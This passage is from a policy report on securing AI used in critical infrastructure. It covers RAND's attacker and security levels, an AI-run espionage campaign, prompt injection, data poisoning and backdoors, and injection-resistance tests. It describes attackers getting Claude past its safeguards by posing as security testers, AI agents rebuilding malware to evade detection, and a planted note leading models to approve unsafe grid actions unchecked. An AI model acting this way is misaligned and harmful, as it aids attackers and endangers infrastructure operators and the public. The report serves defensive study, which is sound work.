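| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State access built up over decades |

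The scale ranks operations, so the same agency can appear at several levels. When an intelligence service tries stolen passwords on hundreds of clinics, the operation takes little effort and ordinary good security practice will often stop it. The same service might mount an OC5 operation against one AI developer.

RAND matched each attacker level with a security level (SL). A developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation, and one at SL4 can probably stop an OC4 operation. RAND is less confident about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Because one defence may fail without anyone noticing, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought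 the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

By 2026 the scale was in common use, at least among people who protect advanced AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it from weights to research methods, and suggested that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) began turning the top level, level 5, into specific requirements, using a catalogue of security controls from NIST. Its first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

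AI companies also cite the levels in their safety policies, though sometimes loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". It also points out that RAND never gave a probability for "likely", so even a company that meets the level exactly has not told outsiders how often it expects to fail.

A more basic objection is that a single scale combines traits that can vary separately, as RAND acknowledged when it published the scale. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead profiles attackers on several dimensions and separates the infrastructure they already control from what they could buy. One of its examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in 1995, to which it assigns a cost of $69 million. On RAND's scale only a state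 has a budget that large, but the cult had neither a state's legal cover nor its power to intercept communications. Separate dimensions are probably more useful to a hospital, which can then plan for an attacker with plenty of time but little money, or for a rich one with no access to insiders.

Planning for a state attacker also raises the question of who should do the defending. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. The answer rated most important was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets, which no company or hospital can provide. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring the company business. It does not list deterrence among the recommendations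 that match Irregular's services, so this result seems less open to suspicion.

### What needs protecting depends on the deployment

RAND's security levels address only the danger that someone steals, copies or mimics a model's weights. This is a sensible worry for the developer of an advanced model, because training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and a thief with a model's weights could run it without restrictions or monitoring. RAND excludes tampering and outages from the report. It also notes that securing particular copies of a model is pointless once the developer has published it.

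The hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records may only rent it over the internet, in which case it has no weights to lose. If spies copy the supplier's weights, the hospital's summaries stay the same. The theft might still hurt the hospital later, because an attacker with a private copy can practise attacks on it, but the hospital can do almost nothing to prevent the theft.

A hospital that runs a public model on its own computers has no weights to keep secret either, since anyone can download the model. But it does need to know that nobody has altered its copy. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that altered weights can make a model perform worse or help someone carry out a targeted attack. Secrecy does matter if the hospital trains the model further on patients' records, because the new weights may retain some of that information.

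Copying the SL5 checklist could harm patients. At that level, RAND wants security to come well ahead of availability, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. A developer can perhaps accept this, but a hospital that needs its summaries at three in the morning can't. The hospital can use RAND's description of attackers, but it needs its own list of what to protect, starting with patients' records, the accuracy of the summaries and the availability of the service.

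### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

RAND's scale rates attackers partly by how many skilled people they have, but AI may make that number a poorer guide to what they can do. The best-known early case is the China-linked campaign that CERT-EU reported. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

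People chose the targets and built the software that gave Claude its tasks. They got around its safeguards by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude then explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen logins and sorted the data it found. People approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work.

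Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. They relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools and had little new technology of their own apart from the software that coordinated the operation.

The 80 to 90% figure leaves out much of the human effort. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that people built the software and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten, the same size as the crime syndicate RAND describes. This suggests that AI saved the group a moderate amount of labour but did not give it new capabilities.

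Outside experts complained that they couldn't check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report gave defenders no technical traces to search for and described techniques that existing products could already detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to intervene. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. A commercial motive is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't prove any particular claim false.

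The link to China also rests largely on Anthropic's word. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, working hours of nine to six, and a pause on a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose owner would probably notice, and suggested that the group wanted attention. The group may simply have found Claude better than the alternatives, and the reports don't show which explanation is right. It seems reasonably certain that the campaign took place and that AI did much of the routine work, but the exact percentage of the work it did is much less certain.

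### Does AI narrow the gap between criminals and states?

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. It describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks each of them would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

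One of its cases resembles the twenty-hospital example. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then gathered login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Even customers with excellent security could have lost their data, because the break-in was at the supplier.

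Criminals also seem to be gaining access to zero-days. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working attack on an unknown flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). They planned to use it on many victims at once, but their own errors probably interfered with the plan. The software's maker has since fixed the flaw.

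States are improving too, so the gap may not close even as criminals become more capable. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that state groups from China, North Korea and Russia also use AI to look for flaws. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Hospitals rely on recognising known malicious files to defend against every kind of attacker, and this technique shortens the time that defence stays useful.

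The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. It found that AI mostly helped people who were already skilled. Beginners got little from it, partly because they could already use ready-made attack programs without understanding them. The effects were larger in spam, social media bots and some romance scams. After January 2026, many more forum members used Claude for programming, but mostly for general tasks, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

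This conflicts with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which notes that underground markets sell AI tools that reduce the skill needed for attacks. The forum study suggests that such products matter less than advertised, since most of the AI use it found involved ordinary commercial models. But products can still let people use skills they haven't learned. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) describes this as "capability packaging", in which a few able people build AI-assisted services and many others rent them. The paper doesn't predict that every small criminal will become an advanced hacker.

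The two bodies of evidence also cover different people. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Hughes and colleagues excluded states and serious organised crime, and a gang able to rob 200 companies has little reason to discuss its methods on a forum. Together, the two bodies of evidence suggest that AI has made the most capable criminals considerably more dangerous and the average criminal only slightly more so.

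AI closes only part of the gap between states and even the best criminals. It reduces the need for staff, speeds up the search for flaws and makes it easier to attack many organisations at once. It doesn't let a gang order a supplier to hand over data, and it does little to help a gang get altered chips into a factory. A gang also still needs to get paid. States keep some advantages in AI itself. The NCSC expects only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own offensive models, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

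The change makes it harder to tell who is attacking. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of a state, and INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, explains that states running influence operations can hire criminal services to make their own role easier to deny. A hospital that finds an intruder may not learn for months whether it is facing criminals or a state. It should therefore base its first-day plan on what the intruder can reach, and preserve the logs in case the intruder has been there for years.

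## How can a deployed AI system be attacked, and what protects it?

The grid assistant in the CSIRO scenario can't operate a switch, so an attacker who wants to do damage with it has to work through the people in the control room. Thapa and colleagues outline how this might happen. In a slightly fuller version of their story:

1. *Someone alters a source.* An attacker gets into a supplier's advisory service, which the assistant reads, and changes a passage on how to isolate a certain line.
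2. *The assistant gives unsafe advice.* A fault occurs and an operator asks what to do. The assistant retrieves the passage and recommends a switching action that looks like ordinary procedure but would overload equipment nearby.
3. *The operator accepts it.* Alarms are sounding, some readings are missing, and the advice cites a document the company trusts.
4. *The error spreads.* The action strains neighbouring networks. Other software reuses the assistant's diagnosis, which ends up in the maintenance plan.
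5. *Staff respond slowly.* They look for a broken device first, and nobody knows whether the company or the supplier should investigate the assistant.

The attacker never enters the control network. The control-room staff also behave fairly reasonably, so telling them to be more careful wouldn't fix much.

### Ways in

The altered passage could contain an instruction addressed to the model, which is called prompt injection, or false information, such as a line rating that is 20% too high. These need different defences, because a model that ignored every planted instruction would still pass on the false rating, since it is supposed to use the information in its documents.

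In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds false examples to the training data to change what the model learns. This can create a *backdoor*, a fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Thapa and colleagues note that such a model can pass its tests if none of them includes the trigger. The defence has to start before training, with records of where the data came from and who changed it.

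An attacker can also tamper with the model itself or with a software update, which could cause multiple systems that use it to fail. Digital signatures and component inventories don't prove that a component behaves safely, so operators also need to test updates, introduce them gradually and be able to restore the previous version.

An attacker with stolen credentials needs no knowledge of AI. Someone with the login of the engineer who maintains the manuals can edit them directly, and the edit will look legitimate. Requiring a second login factor and giving editing rights to only a few people make this harder.

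*Shadow AI* is staff use of AI tools that their organisation hasn't approved. An engineer might paste a network diagram into a public chatbot to get help with a fault, or a nurse might paste in a patient's notes. The information then sits on another company's servers, and the answer enters the workplace without anyone logging or reviewing it. Staff are probably more likely to do this if their organisation gives them no approved tool.

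### Five dimensions of risk

Thapa and colleagues sort the risks into five "dimensions" rather than listing attacks, because a list doesn't explain why one altered document could affect several power networks. The dimensions roughly follow an incident from the attacker's abilities to the victim's recovery. For each one, they describe a gap between the conditions researchers assume and those operators work in.

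| Dimension | In the grid example | What research tends to assume | What operators have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI helps the attacker write a convincing passage | Controlled tests of what attackers can do | Responses that wait for people to check and approve them |
| Entry | The passage reaches the document store | Data and models that researchers can inspect | Suppliers' components that they often can't look inside |
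| Spread | Other tools and networks take up the error | A test system with clear boundaries | Models, data and equipment connected to other sectors |
| Control | The operator has authority but little time to question the advice | Human oversight as a design feature | A need for practical ways to override the system |
| Response | Staff struggle to find the cause | Expert staff and mature tools | Skills and procedures still in development |

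Operators also run their equipment continuously, have few opportunities to test it and can't tolerate many false alarms. A defence that requires full access to the model or frequent retraining may therefore be unusable in a control room, even if it works well in a paper. Thapa and colleagues suggest measuring the time from the first unsafe behaviour to containment. By that measure, a detector that raises an alarm in two seconds achieves little if it then takes forty minutes to find someone with authority to switch the assistant off.

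Their account is a qualitative synthesis, and they warn that their source counts don't show how often anything goes wrong. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a separate survey of 100 papers on AI agents for security work, is consistent with their account. It found that 95% of the systems could run fully autonomously, while only 13% included any human review of their work. Those agents are tools for security teams, so the figures don't describe grid assistants directly, but they suggest that researchers have put more effort into making agents act than into letting people check them.

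### The agencies' four principles

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 addresses operators directly. It is voluntary and has four principles.

Staff should learn how AI fails and keep the skills to work without it. The agencies suggest training people to check its output against another source, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. This check protects the point at which an operator decides whether to accept the AI's advice.

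Before adding AI to operational technology (OT), an operator should ask whether an established technology would do the job. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets a target of 25% less downtime and requires false alarms to be rare.

This principle also covers transparency from suppliers. Contracts should state what AI a product contains, where the model runs and whether the supplier may train on the operator's data. Suppliers should warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. A warning could keep a second grid company from repeating the first one's mistake. Operators should also be able to turn AI features off, and should ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier.

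*Governance and assurance.* Someone has to be responsible for the system, and staff should test it away from live equipment before relying on it. The operator should set performance limits below which it switches back to a non-AI system. The agencies say current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing, so operators can't buy a certified product and assume it is safe for a substation.

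People should approve an AI system's important actions, especially changes to control settings, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Logs should record the system's actions under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the system if it fails or is attacked.

### Separating the networks

In the Purdue model, the assistant sits in the office layers, several boundaries away from the equipment, and the operator can restrict traffic at each boundary. The strictest restriction is a *data diode*, a device whose hardware lets data through in only one direction. The assistant can receive readings from the control network, but an attacker who takes over the assistant cannot send commands back along that link.

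One-way flow wouldn't have stopped the attack in the example, because the operator carried the bad advice across the boundary. But it would have forced the attacker to persuade a person, which is slower and less certain than sending a command.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), published with four US government partners, covers OT security more broadly. Under *zero trust*, nobody gets access merely because they are already on the network. Defenders assume that an intruder is inside and try to limit what they can reach.

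The guide recommends keeping the login systems for office and control networks separate. Groups such as Volt Typhoon steal password databases from office networks, and a shared login system could let them into the control network. Remote workers should connect through a single *jump host*, a well-protected computer that requires a second login factor and can record each session. Suppliers should get access only during agreed maintenance periods.

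Some ordinary security measures could be dangerous in a plant. An aggressive network scan can knock an old controller offline, and a strict login system could lock out an operator during an emergency. The guide therefore calls for closely monitored emergency accounts that staff can use when normal access fails. It also generally recommends digital signatures over full encryption inside the control network, so that an expired certificate won't stop the equipment from communicating.

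The evidence that separation works comes mostly from practical experience. In a commentary on a report by Dragos, a company that sells industrial security, the security training institute SANS says that intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" at industrial sites with well-designed networks. This was not a controlled comparison, but the claim is plausible because an intruder who has to cross more boundaries has more chances to make a mistake.

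Each control interrupts a different part of the attack on the grid assistant:

| Step | What can interrupt it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a source | Limited editing rights, signed documents, a second login factor | A change by an authorised person, or by someone using that person's login |
| The assistant gives unsafe advice | Protection against prompt injection, testing, warnings from the supplier | A believable false fact |
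| The operator accepts it | Human approval with an independent reading or calculation | An error that affects the check as well |
| The error spreads | One-way data flow, fixed equipment limits, records of which tools used the advice | Actions that people take themselves |
| Staff respond slowly | AI logs, agreed responsibilities, a practised manual fallback | Loss of manual skills, or faults nobody has noticed |

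### Can models resist planted instructions?

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which makes it look better than it is. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks, although the original tests of most of those defences had found almost no successful attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on one small model. Averaged across several defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8%. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so those percentages don't measure everyday risk.

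People are also good at finding attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the model did something harmful and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants knew more than most real attackers would, including exactly which action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get only one exchange with the model.

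Even 0.5% isn't very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

Someone altering the grid assistant's documents usually wouldn't see its answers, so they couldn't learn much from each failure. But an attacker with a copy of the same model could test alterations on it privately first.

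Newer models do better against old attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from that competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger test, in which a team of 16 AI agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios to make another model take an action unrelated to the user's request.

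The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attack in 87 scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66 over all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in one each. The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 tries. A good test result can therefore become outdated as attackers improve, even if the tested model doesn't change.

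The test probably makes the models look weaker than they would be in use, because Google switched off the protections that normally surround its Gemini models and because the planted actions were harmless, which gave the models less reason to refuse. In a smaller test on different scenarios with the protections on, an AI attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. The use of harmless actions matters less for the grid, because a request to open a line looks routine and also gives a model little reason to refuse. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep records private should treat the low scores as a reason to put stronger protection around the model.

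Defences outside the model have worked better than those within it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check answers before users saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter can detect a known password much more easily than bad engineering advice.

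Another approach is to restrict an agent's actions with rules that the model can't change. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested such a system, Progent, in three simulated workplaces. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in the messaging service, the most vulnerable workplace. With it, the average success rate across all three was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for an adaptive one. The test included only one kind of adaptive attack, written by hand, so a more determined attacker might do better.

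### Checking the action

Grid operators have an advantage over most users of AI because they can calculate what an action would do to the network. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial AI advice, argues that safety depends on the proposed action, since an assistant can correctly identify a fault and still recommend a dangerous action.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested such a calculation on a small simulated network. A program that stood in for a misled AI produced 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 of them through, while a physical simulation of the network stopped them all. The same simulation was also used to determine which proposals counted as unsafe, so its perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. When the lines could carry 20% less than the simulation assumed, about 30% of unsafe actions passed.

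In the grid example, if the assistant and the check both read the same false line rating, the check will confirm the assistant's answer and the operator will feel reassured.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) studied that problem on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. In each of 1,654 cases, the question was whether some of the installations could export more power without pushing the voltage too high. When an attacker falsified the solar installations' data, a check that relied on those data approved 95% of unsafe requests. A check that also used independent electricity meters approved 3.1%.

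The independent check reads the voltage *y* at four meters, calculates the rise *r* that the action should cause at each, and rejects the action unless

*y* + *r* ≤ 1.05

at all four, where 1 is the network's normal voltage. Suppose the true voltage is 1.042 and the action would raise it by 0.012. The result, 1.054, is too high. If false data make the starting voltage look like 1.030, the ordinary check arrives at 1.042 and approves. The stronger version of the check also tries out part of the change and compares the actual rise with the predicted one.

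Making the check independent took more than adding meters. In an early version, an attacker could report false output from the solar installations and make the predicted rise too small, which let 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from limits set by the grid operator, but attacks designed for the improved check still succeeded 20% of the time. When company records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three electrical phases, 12% of unsafe requests passed, partly because the meters relied on the same labels.

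Xia also had Claude models decide whether to approve the requests. Without an enforced check, they usually chose to read the meters, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit. A planted note saying verification was unnecessary then led the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. An enforced check blocked all three approvals.

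Forcing the models to use a check isn't always necessary, though. In a later experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the full check as an optional tool, and they used it in at least 93% of cases. Making it compulsory didn't reduce their violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from errors in the check itself. The compulsory check did stop a simple program that never checked anything. It is probably still worth having, since an operator can't know in advance which model or planted note will cause trouble.

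Human approval needs independent evidence for the same reason. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 AI agent systems in commercial use and found that all of them relied on people for security. Fifteen prompted users to approve actions as they happened. The paper calls the current state of this oversight "deeply unsatisfying". An operator who sees only the assistant's recommendation and an "approve" button has little basis for refusing. Showing a meter reading from a separate source beside the recommendation would give the operator a better basis for deciding.

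### What operators have in place

SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) surveyed 330 people who work in industrial security. It shows how well operators could detect an intruder, but it covers OT in general, so it can't show how many check AI advice. In the survey, 49% had detection tools designed for OT, and only 10% could fully see what was happening at Purdue level 2, where local supervision systems run. Nearly a third had no central list of remote connection points.

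*SANS State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a summary by Dispel, which sells remote-access products, reports that half of the incidents in operational technology (OT) began with unauthorised outside access. Only 13% of organisations had advanced controls on such access. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* reports that 21.5% of organisations had an OT incident in the past year and that 40.3% of incidents temporarily stopped operations.

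Respondents detected about half of incidents within a day, but 19% took more than a month to fix. Just 14% of respondents felt fully prepared for new threats (Christopher, 2025). Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. Regulation may have helped, but regulated companies may also be larger and have more to spend on security.

Manual fallback seems more common than good monitoring. In an earlier SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. The other 44% might still manage, but they would have to work out how during the incident.

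### What isolation costs

Cutting an AI system off from other networks removes some routes for attackers but also makes the system less useful. An assistant that receives exported data every few minutes can help plan next week's maintenance, but the data may arrive too late to help with a fast-moving fault. A hospital's record summariser needs current records. Operators can reduce the loss by sending the assistant frequent readings over a one-way link, though it still can't request readings from the control network that weren't exported.

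Isolation also slows updates. Staff have to stop many industrial devices to update them, and CISA's April 2026 guide discourages doing this outside planned maintenance unless the danger is unusually high. Delays will matter more as AI finds more software flaws. Many security products are also designed to connect to their supplier. The guide suggests downloading their updates to an intermediate server, which then passes them into the control network. Equipment that can be reached from outside, such as a jump host, should get updates more often.

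Attackers can still reach an isolated network if staff carry in files on USB sticks, someone misconfigures a firewall, or a contractor connects a laptop. The guide therefore tells operators not to buy equipment whose security depends entirely on isolation.

Strict checks on AI advice can also block safe actions. The independent check in Xia's simulation rejected 22% of safe requests, although all of these were within 1% of the voltage limit, so it would probably reject fewer in normal operation. Without an enforced check, the Claude models were even more cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the solar power they could safely have allowed. On a real grid, the rest would go to waste.

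Disconnecting systems during an attack can also cause the outage the attacker wanted. The April guide asks operators to decide beforehand who may order a disconnection and how long each service can run without its usual links. An intruder in a safety system might justify shutting down a plant, while one on an engineer's computer that is already disconnected might not. The decision to disconnect the grid assistant should be easier, provided the control room has practised working without it.

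## How do governments decide which systems to protect first?

The defences in the grid example need money and skilled staff, and no government can provide both to every service that uses AI. Most governments therefore keep lists of the organisations to protect first. Listed organisations get help, legal duties or both, while others usually have to manage alone.

### What a place on the list brings

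In the United States, the president decides which sectors count as critical infrastructure. Each of the 16 sectors has a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency. Organisations in a listed sector can get help with incidents, security software and threat intelligence specific to them, often free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Their duties come mostly from separate laws and vary widely. A nuclear power station must follow detailed security rules, while a small water utility faces few.

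Lead agencies also study the risks to their sectors. A 2023 presidential order, since revoked, required them to assess the risks AI might pose to critical infrastructure, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

CISA now thinks whole sectors are too broad a basis for setting priorities. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, similarly recommends ranking AI risks by the national functions they threaten. This narrower focus is sensible for a small staff, but it could leave out many organisations that the sector lists include, such as county hospitals, whose records systems few people would call national crown jewels.

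The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, covers energy, water, health care, banking, public administration and several other sectors. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. These organisations must assess their risks, check the security of their suppliers, keep backups and plan for a crisis. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures. For the most important organisations, fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

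NIS2 doesn't list AI developers as a category. A hospital that buys an AI tool to summarise patient records must consider the supplier's security, but the supplier has its own duties only if it falls into a listed category, such as cloud computing.

Britain decides which systems count as critical infrastructure separately from which operators have legal security duties. In September 2024 it made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure, which brings closer government attention and support. The legal duties come mainly from 2018 regulations, which require operators of essential services to manage their security risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend these rules to data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT.

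### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. These include safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The act's preamble cites systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud data centres as examples, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

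The grid assistant is harder to classify because it advises people and doesn't protect equipment directly, but the act's definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. Some other AI systems in public services count as high-risk because of how they can affect individuals, such as those that decide who gets public benefits or which emergency call comes first. The hospital's record summariser would probably fall outside the high-risk rules unless it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

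Developers must make high-risk systems resistant to outsiders' attempts to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes protection against poisoned training data, tampered components and deceptive inputs. The systems must also record logs and allow human oversight. An organisation that uses such a system must assign competent staff to oversee it, and must keep its logs for at least six months.

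The EU's AI Act requires security appropriate to the risks but doesn't specify which attackers to defend against. A developer could therefore reasonably plan for criminal gangs when the grid operator using the system is worried about a foreign intelligence service. Public bodies must assess how most listed high-risk systems affect people's rights before using them, but infrastructure safety components are exempt. The act doesn't cover systems used only for national security.

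The act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure and benefits systems. Operators therefore need to check which date applies to their system before relying on a supplier's compliance.

### Should AI be a sector of its own?

In August 2026 the US nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI to the American list as a new sector. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector as organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI. That covers model developers, AI data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

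The proposal uses a four-part test that CISA devised for judging new sectors. The case is stronger on some parts than on others.

| CISA's test | The argument for AI | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The sector's members serve a common function | They all build or run AI | A chip factory and a software laboratory need very different protection, and some members already belong to other sectors |
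| Disruption would be debilitating | Government, banks, energy companies and programmers use AI, often from the same few developers | Frequent use doesn't prove that a service would stop without it |
| Existing rules don't manage the risks | No authority deals with stolen weights, poisoned training data and dependence on a few models together | Agencies could add these risks to the work of existing sectors |
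| Coordination would help | A lead agency could share intelligence and set standards | Existing sectors coordinate unevenly |

For public services, the most important test is what would happen if an AI system failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees used AI at least several times a week. This is weak evidence of what an outage would do, because an employee who uses a chatbot to draft letters can write them without it. Dependence on a few models is better evidence, because a failure in one could disrupt many services at once.

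CISA suggested considering space systems and the bioeconomy as new critical infrastructure sectors, but the 2024 presidential memorandum that renewed the list of sectors added neither. Officials explained that space was already part of many sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI should be added because it faces distinctive threats and has no adequate regulator. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy fairly well, but it answers the objection to space less well because AI is also spreading through every other sector.

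Besides the label, the proposal would require AI companies to report incidents under a 2022 law and have intelligence agencies assess the risks to the sector and share what they can with companies. It would also identify the "systemically important" companies that should get priority, let the lead agency coordinate emergency powers over supply chains, and help speed up construction permits. Congress would pay for research and tell CISA to audit AI data centres and develop enforceable standards. The group wants CISA to lead, partly because it already manages eight sectors.

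Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expects the most advanced models to be covered eventually, whether in a new critical infrastructure sector or an existing one. But he predicted that agencies would fight over who is in charge, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have played larger roles in AI policy under the Trump administration. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official and co-author of the Carnegie study *Load-Bearing*, warned against simply adding another sector when the existing 16 are "all over the place".

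CISA has resisted the idea. Before the proposal came out, Andersen said that AI is a capability that depends on critical infrastructure, but that the data centres and communications networks it runs on are "probably critical".

Listing only data centres would be a narrower reform and easier to define, but it wouldn't cover a stolen or poisoned model. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that no US agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or for leading the national response to an attack. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the government mostly treated AI data centres like any others, with no separate security requirements.

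No AI designation appears to have followed by early December 2026. The administration has chosen more flexible measures. In July it introduced ANCHOR-CI, a programme that lets CISA call meetings quickly about a new threat and its director add individual companies to existing sectors. In February CyberScoop reported plans for a centre where AI companies could share information about threats. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, who holds that post, warned in October against overregulating AI and called for closer cooperation with industry. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from late November, describes a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems.

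A new AI sector would mainly protect suppliers. A hospital that uses AI would stay in the health sector because AI isn't its main purpose. It would benefit if its supplier became harder to attack, but it would still have to fix its own passwords and backups.

### What a group of experts ranked first

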